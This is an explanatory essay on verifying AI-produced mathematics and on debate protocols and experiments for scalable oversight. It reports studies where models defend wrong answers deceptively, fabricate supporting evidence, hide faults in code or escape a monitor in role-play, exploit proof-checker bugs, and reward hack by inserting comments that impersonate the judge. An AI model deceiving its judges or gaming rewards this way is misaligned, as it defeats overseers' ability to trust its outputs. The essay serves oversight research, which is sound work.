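A short statement takes minutes to read. Maier describes the file that states the matrix multiplication theorem as short and readable. A reader can see from the file that the formal version leaves out division, which the paper's main theorem allows, though this makes little difference for the exponent. Other statements depend on long chains of definitions. The company Axiom announced a formal proof of the classification of finite simple groups, the basic building blocks of all finite groups. According to Xena Project, about 5,600 lines of definitions determine what the theorem says, and the project's author had met nobody who claimed to have checked all the important ones. The best evidence that the statement is right is that the proof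 works, since a wrong definition would probably make the theorem false. But a working proof would not reveal a mistake that made the theorem weaker.

People can also assume that a check covered more than it did. OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers in October 2026. For around 38 of the 290 results that came with Lean code, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper claims to prove Lech's 1960 multiplicity conjecture, but the headline theorem in its code is a corollary. OpenAI had not claimed that the code proved more. The small website Artificial Wasteland reviewed its own 26 Lean files in *The Footprint Moved*. All of them passed six kernels, but thirteen statements on the site's pages went beyond what the files proved.

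### A checked theorem with an unchecked explanation

A Lean proof may also differ from the written proof it accompanies. In *Navier-Stokes Lost in Translation*, Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026) gave ChatGPT a false proof of the true claim that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1. The false proof factors the expression as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the original expression equals 1. When asked to put this argument into Lean, the model used the correct factors, (x − 1)²(x + 1), and produced a valid proof. Lean's check confirmed the theorem but was not evidence for the argument the model had been given.

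Bastounis and colleagues found similar differences between the written and Lean versions of OpenAI's proof that solutions to the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the flow of fluids, can become infinite in finite time. One written estimate needs control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the corresponding Lean estimate needs five. Scientific American had reported that certification in Lean "all but guarantees its correctness", which is reasonable for the theorem. But a mathematician who uses the paper's stronger estimate elsewhere is relying on a step that Lean did not check. They do not claim that the written proof is wrong.

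In *Mathematics with large language models as provers and verifiers*, Le Duc and Liberti (2025) have models write a proof and translate it into Lean, while a person compares only the premises and conclusion. If neither the person nor Lean makes a mistake, this guarantees that the formal proof is correct, but not that the prose proof is. Even this limited human check took longer than they expected, and they told readers not to treat any of their results as correct yet.

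### Axioms and faulty kernels

A Lean file can declare axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof, so a prover could declare the desired theorem as an axiom. Checkers therefore have Lean list the axioms a theorem depends on, and normally allow only three standard ones. Running the kernel can't show that these three are free of contradiction. Hales cites a 1997 paper by Benjamin Werner that translates a version of the logic behind Lean into standard set theory with added assumptions about very large infinite sets. Because of this translation, any contradiction in that logic would also give a contradiction in the set theory.

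The kernel is also a program, so it can have bugs. On 25 July 2026, Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture. According to the conjecture, every starting number eventually leads to 1 if one keeps halving even numbers and replacing odd numbers N with 3N + 1. Lean accepted the disproof, and so did a week-old version of nanoda, a separately written checker. De Moura (2026), in *Postmortem for Kernel Soundness Bug #14576*, explains that the two programs had unrelated bugs. Lean's kernel failed to check one part of a definition, and the disproof had an expression there that the old nanoda wrongly accepted. Lean's developers had a fix ready an hour after they received the bug report.

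In *Why is it all in the kernel?*, Paulson (2026) took the episode as a reason to doubt the value of second checkers, and knew of no case in which one had caught an error that a proof assistant's own kernel had missed. But two days later de Moura reported that an OpenAI system had since found several more mistakes in Lean's kernel, and that nanoda caught all of them. Two kernels, like two readers, help to the extent that their weaknesses differ, and an optimizer would look for a weakness they share.

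Lean's developers responded with kernels that come with proofs of their own. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, describes con-leche, the checker that mathematicians used on the Riemann hypothesis. Under Breitner's supervision, Claude wrote con-leche and a proof that it never accepts a contradiction. The original Lean kernel checked this proof, which assumes that the underlying set theory is consistent. A bug in the compiler could still affect con-leche, so Breitner also produced a version in another programming language. Some trust is still necessary, but a prover would now have to get a false proof past several very different programs at once. Breitner had not seen an AI agent try to exploit a bug in Lean without being asked to.

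Bugs outside the kernel can also mislead people. Ilunga (2026), in *A "proof" of Fermat's Last Theorem that fits the margin*, used a bug in how Lean cuts up strings of text to make a nonsensical proof appear with blue check marks.

### Subjects without a formal language

Mathematicians can reduce a dispute to axioms that nearly all of them accept, but in other subjects most disputes are about the premises. One could write the false argument about the two water pipes in Lean, with Bernoulli's principle and a description of the pipes as axioms. Lean's kernel would confirm what follows from those axioms, but not that the description fits real pipes.

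The historian's case would lose even more. The kernel could confirm that three genuine finds of foreign pottery establish trade between two towns, if an axiom says that three are enough. But other historians would question that axiom and whether each find is genuine, and the kernel would accept both without evidence. Deciding whether to believe them takes human judgement, so a checker who cannot judge them alone still needs help, perhaps from a second prover who argues the other side.

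## Debate protocols designed against obfuscated arguments

A second prover helps the judge only if the honest side can win without solving a much harder problem than the dishonest side. The original rules for debate don't ensure this, as the false claims about the factors of RSA-2048 showed. Theorists have since tried several changes to the rules.

### Debaters with unlimited power

The result that debate can settle any question in PSPACE depends on repeatedly halving a dispute. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2026) sketch how this works in *Debate is efficient with your time*. Suppose a computation needs little memory but runs for 2¹⁰⁰ steps, and a debater claims that it outputs "yes". The debater writes down what the memory holds at the halfway point. The opponent says which half of the run is wrong, the debater writes down the memory at the midpoint of that half, and so on. After 100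 rounds only one step is left, and the judge can check it.

In every round, the opponent has to know which half contains the error, so the result depends on the debaters having unlimited computing power. Irving and colleagues described their complexity results as "analogies only" and did not expect practical machine learning to solve every problem in PSPACE.

The 2026 paper also shows how little of such a debate the judge has to read. One debater writes down the value of every gate in a circuit, a network of simple logical operations that computes the answer. The opponent names one gate whose value does not follow from its two inputs, and the judge reads the gate's name and the three values. In a circuit with a million gates, the name takes 20 bits and the values take three, so the judge reads 23 bits. In general, a judge who reads a number of bits proportional to the logarithm of the question's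 length can settle exactly the questions in PSPACE/poly, which is PSPACE with some fixed extra information for each length of question. The judge can't read much less than this when the answer depends on every bit of the question. For a million-bit question of this kind, the judge must read at least about 20 bits.

The judge's reading time is therefore not the obstacle. The theorem still assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, and whether it holds for weaker debaters is an open question. But when the circuit is small enough to write out, an opponent with ordinary computing power can find the bad gate by checking each gate in turn.

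### Writing out the whole argument

*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), by Brown-Cohen, Irving and Georgios Piliouras, applies this idea to arguments that rely on human judgement. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* gives the example of a researcher who wants to know whether caffeine helps college students learn. The researcher plans to find the relevant studies, discard any with clear methodological flaws, and combine the rest statistically. Deciding whether a study is clearly flawed takes human judgement, and asking an expert about every study would be expensive.

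In doubly-efficient debate, one debater carries out the plan and writes down every step, including a prediction of what an expert would say about each study. The opponent points to one step it considers wrong. The judge checks only that step, asking a human at most one question. If experts' answers vary, the debater instead predicts how often they would say yes, and the judge can test a disputed prediction by asking the question several times.

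The honest debater needs only slightly more computation than carrying out the plan would take, even if the dishonest one uses far more. The prover can't hide an error, because an opponent can always find it by going through the written steps. The same rules work when an AI system proposes a solution and argues for it, provided that people could verify the whole argument given enough time.

The drawback is that somebody has to write out the whole argument in steps that people can judge. For the claim that RSA-2048 has no factors, this would mean about 10³⁰⁸ divisions. Less artificial cases have the same difficulty. A model may answer a question quickly with a shortcut it learned from its training data, while an argument that people can check is about as long as the training data.

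Splitting the argument into levels would shorten it. Suppose an argument has 1,000 steps that only the debaters can judge, and explaining each one to a human takes another 1,000 steps. The full version has a million steps. If the debater writes only the short version and then expands the one step that the opponent challenges, the total is just 2,000 steps. But the opponent must pick out the flawed step from the short version, which is infeasible when the argument is obfuscated.

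### Testing the prover with planted problems

The same post proposes letting the opponent test whether the prover can answer the type of question its argument depends on. In the factoring case, the opponent chooses two large primes and multiplies them. It then asks a fresh copy of the prover, which has not seen the debate, to say which intervals contain a factor of the product. If the copy claims that no interval does, as the prover did in the debate, the opponent can prove it wrong because it knows the primes.

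For this to work, the opponent must be able to create problems with a hidden answer, called a trapdoor, and the prover must be unable to tell them from the problems in the debate. Cryptographic hash functions show that the opponent cannot always do this. A hash function scrambles a text into a short string, and the only known way to obtain a chosen string is trial and error. For example, the problem might be to find an addition to a given random text that makes the hash equal a fixed string, such as all zeros. The opponent cannot plant an answer, because finding even one text and addition that work takes the same long search.

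Planting an answer becomes easy if the puzzle is changed slightly so that the required string is part of the puzzle and can vary. The opponent picks a random answer, hashes it, and presents the result as the required string. The difference seems to be whether the opponent can choose the output, but the post does not establish which problems in general allow trapdoors.

A commenter made the more basic objection that the fresh copy could just say "I don't know". A respondent conceded that the protocol would need a way to show that the planted problems are as hard as the original ones, so that repeatedly answering "I don't know" would count against the prover. Nobody knew how to formalize that, and the theorists turned to a different protocol.

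### Putting probabilities on the prover's claims

That protocol is prover-estimator debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues published in 2025 and corrected in a version dated July 2026. The opponent no longer has to say which part of the argument is wrong. It acts as an estimator and states how likely each part is to be true. The debate runs as follows:

1. The prover answers a yes-or-no question, and the estimator gives a probability that the answer is yes.
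2. The prover says whether that probability is too high, too low or about right, and splits the question into q subquestions whose answers determine the original answer.
3. The estimator gives a probability for every possible combination of answers to the subquestions.
4. A random draw picks one combination according to those probabilities, and the prover wins or loses points depending on what it implies for the original question.
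5. The prover picks one subquestion, and the procedure repeats from step 2 with the estimator's probability for that subquestion.

After d splits, a human answers the last subquestion. The prover then wins points from the estimator or loses points to it, depending on how far the estimator's answer was above or below the human's.

The scoring in step 4 checks whether the estimator is consistent. Suppose the estimator gave a yes a 70% probability and the prover called this too low. The prover wins 0.3 points if the draw implies a yes and loses 0.7 if it implies a no. If the estimator's new probabilities also make a yes 70% likely, the prover's average gain is zero (0.7 × 0.3 − 0.3 × 0.7). The prover gains on average only by correctly predicting the direction in which the estimator will contradict itself or the human will contradict the estimator.

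Suppose a dishonest prover supports a false answer with ten subclaims, exactly one of which is false, and neither side can tell which. Under the old rules, the opponent had to pick the false one, with a 10% chance of being right. The estimator can now say that one of the ten is false and give each a 10% chance of being the false one, or 1/q if there are q subclaims.

The prover must then pick a subclaim and say whether the estimator is too confident or too doubtful about it. If the prover says too doubtful, it wins 0.1 points in the nine cases out of ten where the subclaim is true and loses 0.9 in the remaining case, so its average score is again zero. If the prover hides the error again at the next level, the estimator is off by only 1/q², or 0.01, on nearly every claim the prover might choose.

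Previously, the opponent lost unless it could locate a flaw in the argument. These rules shift the burden of finding an error to the prover, which gains nothing unless it can locate a flaw in the estimator's doubts. Brown-Cohen and Irving (2025) compare this to reviewing a program that puts all its logic into one giant function, in *Prover-Estimator Debate*, a post about an earlier version of the protocol. The reviewer may be sure that the program contains bugs without being able to say where, and the programmer probably doesn't know where they are either.

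### Why an honest argument has to be stable

An estimator can also use vague doubt against a true answer, so the protocol must let an honest prover overcome it. This is possible if small errors about the subclaims cannot add up to a large error about the conclusion. An argument is ρ-stable if, for every ε > 0, an estimator whose probability of error is at most ε on each subclaim has a probability of error of at most ρε on the conclusion.

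Suppose all ten of the historian's pottery finds are genuine and any three would establish the trade. To reject the conclusion, the estimator has to claim that at least eight finds are misidentified. If it gives each find at most a probability ε of being misidentified, it expects at most 10ε misidentified finds, so the probability it gives to eight or more can be at most 10ε/8. The argument is therefore stable with ρ = 1.25. If the argument needs all ten finds, the estimator can claim that exactly one is misidentified and that each is equally likely to be the one. It is then off by only 0.1 on each find but rejects the conclusion with certainty, so ρ is 10.

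Brown-Cohen and colleagues give the example of a claim that most published studies support a drug, when two-thirds of them do. As with the 66 papers out of 99, reversing the majority means changing about a quarter of the favourable studies to unfavourable. If the estimator picks that quarter at random, it is off by 1/4 on each favourable study and completely wrong about the majority, so ρ is 4.

The points at stake grow by a factor of ρ in each round. An estimator that is wrong about the main claim can shrink its error by spreading it over the subclaims, but stability limits the reduction to a factor of ρ per round, and the higher stakes cancel that reduction. With ρ = 4 and three splits, an estimator that calls a true claim certainly false saves 1/256 of a point at the start. To stay consistent, it must be off by at least 1/64 on some subclaim at the bottom, where the full stakes apply,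 so it loses at least four times what it saved.

An honest prover with a correct proof of a thousand steps does badly under the same rules. Suppose it splits the proof into ten parts, each part into ten, and each of those into ten single steps. The estimator falsely says that exactly one of the thousand steps is wrong and that every step is equally likely to be the wrong one. Its probabilities are then off by 0.1 for each of the ten parts, 0.01 for each part at the next level, and 0.001 for each single step. The prover knows that every step is right, but it can win only 0.001 points by challenging one, which is less than the 1/256 (about 0.004) that the estimator saved by denying the theorem.

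A dishonest prover whose proof contains one hidden error would win zero points on average, so the two cases differ by only 0.001 points, and the protocol treats both as failures. Setting ρ to 10 would let the honest proof pass, but telling honest provers from dishonest ones would then take about as many debates as the proof has steps. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest handing mathematical subclaims to a proof assistant and keeping prover-estimator debate for claims that rest on many pieces of uncertain evidence.

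### What the theorem guarantees

The main theorem has two parts. Here n is the length of the question, and η is a margin of error that can be as small as one likes.

- **Completeness:** If the prover can correctly answer every subquestion of a ρ-stable argument, it has a strategy that wins at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points on average, however powerful the estimator is.
- **Soundness:** For every strategy the prover might use, there is an estimator that holds it to at most P/ρ^(d+1) + η points on average, where P is the proportion of questions that the prover answers correctly.

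The estimator in the second part is a circuit of size O(q · 2^(3q) · n · d²/η²), and each of its gates may query the prover's strategy. Soundness does not require stability, so an unstable argument can cause an honest prover to lose the debate but does not help a dishonest one win.

A prover that always tells the truth with stable arguments therefore wins at least 1/ρ^(d+1), while one that lies on a tenth of the questions wins at most nine-tenths of that, plus η. With ρ = 4 and three splits, these bounds are 1/256 and 0.9/256 + η, so η must be very small for the first to exceed the second. According to a second theorem, η must be about 1/12,800 for a prover trained in this setting to be right more than 90% of the time. The factor 1/η² in the estimator's size is then about 160 million.

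The size also grows exponentially with the number of subclaims, q, because the estimator gives a probability for each of the 2^q combinations of answers. The factor 2^(3q) is 64 for two subclaims, about a billion for ten, and about 10⁸⁹ for a prover who lists 99 studies at once. These are upper bounds, and a better estimator might be smaller. Brown-Cohen and colleagues treat q as a small constant. But a small q does not help a conjunctive argument. If a prover splits a million-step proof in two at each level, every split has ρ = 2, and twenty levels give 2²⁰, again about a million.

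The proof of soundness shows that a good estimator exists, but not how to build one. It starts with an estimator that assigns equal probability to all combinations and corrects it whenever the prover could tell its probabilities from the truth. The number of corrections has a limit that does not depend on how hard the subclaims are. But each correction uses the true answers, which nobody has, so in practice training would have to find the estimator. The guarantee is also an average over many questions, so the judge may still get a particular one wrong.

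An earlier preprint had a mistake in this theorem because it defined stability through conditional probabilities, meaning the chance that a subclaim is true given the answers to other subclaims. The corrected definition uses the overall probability of each subclaim. The two definitions differ when errors occur together. Suppose the estimator assigns a 10% chance that one laboratory misidentified all ten finds. If all ten are genuine, the estimator is off by only 0.1 on each find considered separately. But given that the first nine are misidentified, the estimator is certain that the tenth is too, which is an error of 1. A definition that considers only small conditional errors would exclude this estimate, even though a prover who challenges one find can win only 0.1. Chen, Li and Xun, who later joined as authors, found and fixed the mistake.

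### How much this changes

In a comment on the 2025 post, Barnes was impressed by the technical work but did not think it should much change anyone's view of whether obfuscated arguments are a problem, and found the paper's title a little misleading. Ignoring every argument that might be obfuscated had always been a way to avoid being deceived. The difficulty was to do that without also rejecting honest arguments, and Barnes did not think that the new protocol solved the original examples. (The July 2026 version keeps the title, *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, but its abstract says that the protocol mitigates the problem.)

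Irving agreed with Barnes and added that later experiments had been too weak to detect the problem. Jacob Pfau, another researcher in the discussion, questioned Barnes's conclusion. He expected that most people who knew about obfuscated arguments had not realized that these arguments threaten only completeness, and he thought those people should change their views considerably. He also thought debate's practical value would depend on how much the training costs.

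Barnes's assessment holds up better on how many true conclusions debate can establish. Brown-Cohen and Irving write that they have not resolved whether most questions have stable arguments. They prove, under the definition used at the time, that a stable argument exists when enough independent evidence supports the truth, but they do not know whether a human judge can tell if three pieces of evidence are independent. Pfau suggested a test case in which debaters argue about whether a textbook uses one theorem to prove another, and the judge cannot see the book. It is unclear what would count as independent evidence in that case.

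Pfau is right that the soundness result for prover-estimator debate is new. Under the earlier rules, a judge could not trust the outcome if debaters were allowed to split an argument repeatedly, and writing the argument out in full was often impossible. Prover-estimator debate lets the judge rely on some arguments that are too long to write out.

Prover-estimator debate requires the two sides to be about equally capable. When a commenter asked what happens if the prover knows where the flaw is and the estimator does not, Irving replied that the theory assumes both have the same methods available, as two copies of one model would. If the prover is a stronger or very different model, it may produce arguments that the estimator can't defend against.

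### A simpler protocol and its limit

In October 2026, Li and colleagues published a protocol for the same stable arguments that does not need an estimator. The prover splits a claim into subclaims and says which are true. If the opponent shows that the conclusion is too sensitive to errors in the subclaims, the prover loses at once. Otherwise, the opponent picks a subclaim at random, giving more weight to those the conclusion depends on most, and the debate continues from that subclaim.

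The opponent chooses the smallest total weight for which any set of errors large enough to reverse the conclusion has a combined weight of at least 1. Suppose the historian's trade claim requires a genuine inscribed tablet and at least three genuine finds out of ten, and the prover says all eleven objects are genuine. The tablet gets a weight of 1 because an error there alone would reverse the conclusion. Each find gets 1/8 because at least eight would have to be fake to reverse it. The weights add up to 2.25, which is the value of ρ for this argument. The opponent therefore picks the tablet 44% of the time and each find about 6% of the time. If the conclusion is false, either the tablet or at least eight of the finds are fake, so the opponent has at least a 44% chance of picking a false subclaim.

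The opponent picks a false subclaim with probability at least 1/ρ in each round, so it catches a lie with probability at least 1/ρᵈ over d rounds. If each claim rests on 99 subclaims and ρ is 4, the third level of subclaims contains nearly a million claims. The opponent still has at least a 1 in 64 chance of catching a lie in one debate, and 191 debates are enough for a 95% chance of catching it at least once.

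The guarantee holds for each question, not just on average, and the opponent's strategy works against every prover. In prover-estimator debate, by contrast, the estimator's strategy is specific to one prover, so training would have to update the estimator several times for each change to the prover.

The new protocol rejects the same fragile arguments as the old one, because Li and colleagues' lower bound for debaters who can only ask people individual questions still applies. They note that the methods behind IP = PSPACE get around such limits by using the internal structure of the computation. Doing this with human judgement would require something like the source code for that judgement. *How to Avoid Debate* (2026), by Liyan Chen, Yael Tauman Kalai and Zoe Xi, shows that a single prover is enough when a computation would still give the right result if a small share of the human answers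 were wrong, or when those answers follow a simple algebraic pattern. The first condition is a special case of stability, and there is no reason to expect human judgements to meet the second.

Barnes hoped for a protocol that could recognize when debaters understand an argument well enough to quickly find a flaw if there were one. Nobody has published such a protocol, but the lower bound does not rule one out, since debaters might learn more about the answers from such understanding than from separate questions.

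### When the judge is wrong

All of these protocols end with a human answering a small question, and the theorems assume that this answer is correct, or correct on average if people's answers vary. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) asked how badly debate fails if the judge is biased, and warned that debaters might learn to exploit a "bug" in the human judge.

Systematic mistakes do more damage than random ones, because a debater can look for them and the judge can't correct them by asking several people. In the discussion of the 2025 post, a commenter imagined people who rate cheerful claims as probable and gloomy ones as improbable. The prover writes the subclaims and also chooses which one goes to the human, so it can word its case cheerfully. An estimator that gives the true probabilities loses points whenever the human disagrees. If it predicts the human's bias instead,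 its estimates may contradict one another, and it loses points for that. Li and colleagues' protocol doesn't let the prover choose the subclaim, but the prover still writes the subclaims.

Irving's reply separated two questions: whether people would reach the right answer if they examined every branch of the argument, and whether a debate that examines only one branch leads to the same result. The theorems address only the second. As an example of human error, Irving cited AI safety research, where people like to be optimistic that a new scheme will work. In *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (2025), Irving looks for protocols that could withstand some such errors, for instance by changing when people are consulted, how they are trained and whether the debate includes counterarguments.

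Voudouris, in *What Happens When They're Smarter Than Us?*, also argues that debaters can steer a debate towards a judge's blind spots, and proposes a jury as a partial remedy. How much a jury helps depends on whether the jurors make the same mistakes. If each of eleven jurors is independently wrong 30% of the time, the majority is wrong only about 8% of the time. But if a question triggers a bias that makes each juror wrong 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 75% of the time, which is worse than a single juror. A prover that can choose its subclaims has a reason to look for such questions. Human judges have shown biases of this kind in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (2026), where they sided with a debater who used a biased argument in 121 of 196 cases.

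## What experiments with weaker judges have found

Experiments can test how often real judges, human or AI, reach the right answer. The usual comparison is consultancy, in which one capable party argues for an answer and nobody argues against it. Researchers choose questions with known answers so that they can score the judges, and they put the judge at a disadvantage, for example by hiding a text or by using a weaker model as the judge.

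Saunders and colleagues (2022) compared how well language models generate answers, tell good answers from bad ones and write critiques. Larger models wrote better critiques, but their answers were harder to criticize. Early debates of one or two turns did not help people answer reading-comprehension questions. Michael and colleagues (2023) had more success when the debaters could read a passage that the judge could not see. Judges did better after debate than after consultancy, where the consultant caused many of their errors by obscuring the relevant evidence. Khan and colleagues (2024) found that debates between stronger language models also helped weaker models acting as judges, and that optimizing the debaters for persuasiveness made the judges more accurate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) also used questions where the judge could see everything the debaters saw. On those questions,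 debate did not consistently beat asking the judge directly. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) suggests that part of debate's earlier success came from bringing hidden evidence to the judge, not from better checking.

### People and AI models as judges

In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) recruited people online to judge claims about ten scientific and technological developments that few people know well. One question was whether American policy in the 1970s restricted an existing market for supersonic aircraft or only supported exploratory research. About half of the participants began with a mistaken general belief, such as that supersonic aircraft had never existed. In the main debate condition, each person chose between two statements, read a debate in which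 two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 each made three arguments of up to 100 words, and then chose again. The researchers collected 507 judgments across five procedures, including consultancy and group discussion.

The share of right answers rose from 41.3% to 57.6% after debate. After consultancy it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, although people became more confident. The 92 people in the debate group went from 38 right answers to 53, which is from below the 50% expected from guessing to a little above it. Part of that rise could come from unsure people guessing again, which would move the score towards 50% even if the debate didn't help. With about 90 people in one group and 80 in the other, the nine-point difference between the final scores for debate and consultancy could easily be due to chance. The experiment is better evidence that a debate can correct some mistaken beliefs than that its verdict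 is reliable.

Highly confident judges were right more often than judges overall. When Carro and colleagues pooled the debate and group-discussion conditions, 61.3% of the judgments after debate were right. Just over a quarter of judges rated their confidence at 85 or more out of 100, and 75.0% of them were right. A vote weighted by confidence gave the best result, 65.3%. Letting people discuss the debate afterwards did not help.

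The same kind of debate had mixed effects on AI judges. GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, though that drop could be due to chance, and the small open model Gemma-3-4B's fell from 72.3% to 47.5%, slightly worse than guessing. Carro and colleagues suggest that debate helps most when it supplies information the judge lacks. The AI judges had probably seen most of the facts during training, so the debates gave them little new information and could still mislead them. GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4 were still more accurate after the debates than the people were, so these results don't show that people are better judges in general.

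The experiment also offers evidence on whether juries can correct a judge's biases. Carro and colleagues prompted AI judges to hold correct or mistaken background beliefs and had panels of seven discuss each debate. When all seven were copies of Claude Sonnet 4, judges in the minority abandoned a right answer 16.5% of the time but switched from a wrong answer to the right one only 8.6% of the time. In panels of different models, the figures were 11.1% and 27.8%, and discussion raised accuracy from 58.3% to 64.3%. This fits the expectation that jurors help only if they make different mistakes, though the prompts for the mixed panels also gave judges different personas, which may explain some of the benefit.

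### When a critic helps the judge

Many earlier experiments required the consultant to defend a wrong answer half the time, which can make consultancy look less useful than it is in ordinary use. Elasky and colleagues instead had a model solve a problem and defend its own answer. In the debate condition, the same model also played a critic, which said whether it agreed with the answer and argued for its view. A weaker model that could see the whole problem then judged whether the answer was right. The problems were 976 programming tasks and 120 logic puzzles, all with computer-checkable answers.

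The researchers scored the judges with macro-F1, which gives equal weight to recognizing right and wrong answers. They also reviewed transcripts in which the judge reached a correct verdict, to see how often it had checked the answer itself.

| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate over consultancy, in points | Judge checked the answer (consultancy) | Judge checked the answer (debate) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
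| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 7.3 to 14.0, depending on the judge's prompt | 99% | 98% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Logic | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.5 | Logic | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (could be chance) | 82% | 31% |
| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (could be chance) | 67% | 53% |

In the three pairings where debate helped, the critic was better than the judge alone at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's objections. A critic might give an input on which the proposed program fails. The judges' scores came within three points of the critic's. The judges accepted fewer wrong answers than after consultancy and rejected right ones about as often. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge, and the judge tended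 to summarize the critic's opinion instead of testing it.

The generation–verification gap, which is how much better a model is at checking answers than at finding them, did not predict where debate would help. The stronger model had this gap in all five pairings, but debate did not help in two of them. For debate to help, the critic also had to notice errors that the judge would otherwise miss. Christiano's proposal to use AI systems to search for flaws in other AI systems' work depends on the critic being able to do this, as well as on checking being easy.

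Most of the gain came from the critic's first statement. In the three successful pairings, judges who saw only the opening statements agreed with judges who saw the full debate in 94–99% of cases. Extra computation doesn't seem to explain the gain, since judges on the programming tasks still did worse with two consultants than with debate.

Five pairings are too few to establish a rule. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, updated in June 2026 with results from mathematics) instead describes the condition as a minimum level of capability in the judge. The programming results fit both descriptions. The judge that benefited could solve 65% of the problems by itself, and the two that did not could solve 59% and 52%.

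### Deceptive provers and fabricated evidence

The solvers in those experiments were trying to answer correctly. In an experiment with no human participants, Zhang and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 the correct answer to each of 198 graduate-level science questions and told it to defend a wrong one. The weaker Claude Haiku 4.5 could question it for up to 12 rounds. Haiku rejected most of the defences but accepted the wrong answer in 12 runs, or 6.1%. When the researchers also told Sonnet that a smaller model was questioning it and asked it to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 wrong answers, or 9.1%. The difference between the two rates could be due to chance.

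Haiku accepted honest mistakes more often than these lies. When Sonnet tried to answer the same questions correctly but got its first answer wrong, Haiku accepted that answer unchanged in 7 of 47 cases, or about 15%. A likely reason is that honest mistakes fall on questions that are hard for both models, whereas Sonnet also lied on the easy ones.

On a harder set of 513 questions from Humanity's Last Exam, Haiku accepted 32% of Sonnet's wrong first answers and only 25% of its right ones, so its acceptance did not indicate that an answer was correct. Gemini 3.1 Pro did better when it questioned GPT-5.5 on the same set, accepting 37% of the wrong answers and 73% of the right ones. The low rates of 6.1% and 9.1% therefore depend on questions the verifier can follow. They also come from only two sets of instructions to the prover, and a prover trained against Haiku might succeed far more often.

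A prover can also mislead by inventing its premises. In *The Facade of Truth*, Wan, Wu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4.1 turn real news articles into false claims and write supporting evidence, such as made-up expert statements and leaked reports. The model then revised each piece to remove conflicts with known facts. Seven models rated their belief in the claims from 1 to 5 across 4,800 cases. The fabricated evidence raised the ratings by an average of 93.0%. GPT-5's average rating of the subtlest false claims rose from 1.94 to 3.91.

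The evidence became persuasive only after it was rewritten. First drafts left GPT-5 slightly more doubtful of those claims than no evidence at all (1.72), but one round of review and rewriting raised the rating to 3.57. An optimizer similarly keeps revising an argument until the checker stops objecting. The judge in this experiment, GPT-5, was the stronger model, so greater general ability did not protect it. Reasoning at length did not help either. Qwen-turbo rated false claims 23.1% higher with its reasoning switched on, which Wan and colleagues attribute to a preference for conclusions that fit the text it was given.

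The models had to judge from that text, and it is often reasonable to believe a claim more after reading expert statements that support it. The experiment therefore shows more about how easily models accept invented premises than about any weakness in following an argument. Wan and colleagues reduced the effect by having another model first describe what the evidence was meant to make readers believe. When GPT-4.1 wrote these warnings, ratings fell by an average of 31.8%. All the rated claims were false, so the result doesn't show whether such warnings would also make a model doubt true claims.

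### Oversight across a wider gap

The experiments so far compare particular pairs of models. Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025), in *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight*, tried to estimate how the overseer's chances change as the gap in capability grows. They had models play four games:

- In debate, a judge chooses between two answers after two models argue for them.
- In Mafia, based on the party game, five villagers try to identify the player who is secretly eliminating them.
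- In a programming game, a reviewer looks for a fault that another model has hidden in the code.
- In a role-play, a monitor tries to stop a fictional AI system from escaping.

They gave each model an Elo rating for each role. In this chess rating system, a player with a 400-point lead wins about ten games out of eleven. They then compared these ratings with the models' general ratings from a website where people vote for the better of two answers, and fitted a line to each comparison.

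From these lines they estimated how often oversight would succeed if the strongest model were 400 general points above the first overseer. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia, 10.0% for the programming game and 9.4% for the role-play, and they were lower for even stronger models. Debate's figure is so much higher partly because a judge who picks a side at random is right half the time, whereas random players almost never win the other games.

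The estimates already allow for oversight in stages, where a trusted model checks a somewhat stronger one, which then checks an even stronger one. Splitting the capability gap makes each stage easier, but every stage has to succeed. If three stages each have an independent 80% chance of success, the chance that all three succeed is about 51%.

The fitted lines also differed between games. More capable debaters were no better at misleading the judge, while more capable judges did better. In the programming game, capability helped the attacker more than the reviewer, but mainly because stronger models more often produced a hidden fault that worked. Among the faults that worked, those from stronger models were no harder to detect. Engels and colleagues measured only single stages, and they prompted the deceivers to misbehave. They also assumed that two debaters would argue against each other,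 although advanced models might cooperate to deceive the judge.

### Training models against a judge

Prompting a model to deceive tests a judge less severely than training does. If the judge's verdicts serve as the reward, a model can learn to exploit the judge's mistakes instead of doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. Wen and colleagues found a similar effect with human evaluators in their RLHF experiment.

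Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, trained models to win debates about long texts. AI judges answered questions about the texts more accurately after the debaters were trained. Training consultants, which argue without an opponent, to persuade the judge did not improve accuracy.

In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) put a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class through a long training run on competition-style mathematics problems, with the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite as a fixed judge. They used the known right answers only to measure progress. Without a critic, the model learned to write solutions containing comments that impersonated the judge or an opponent. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained such comments. The judge's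 reviews shrank from about 3,000 words to 500, and it approved more solutions while fewer of them were right.

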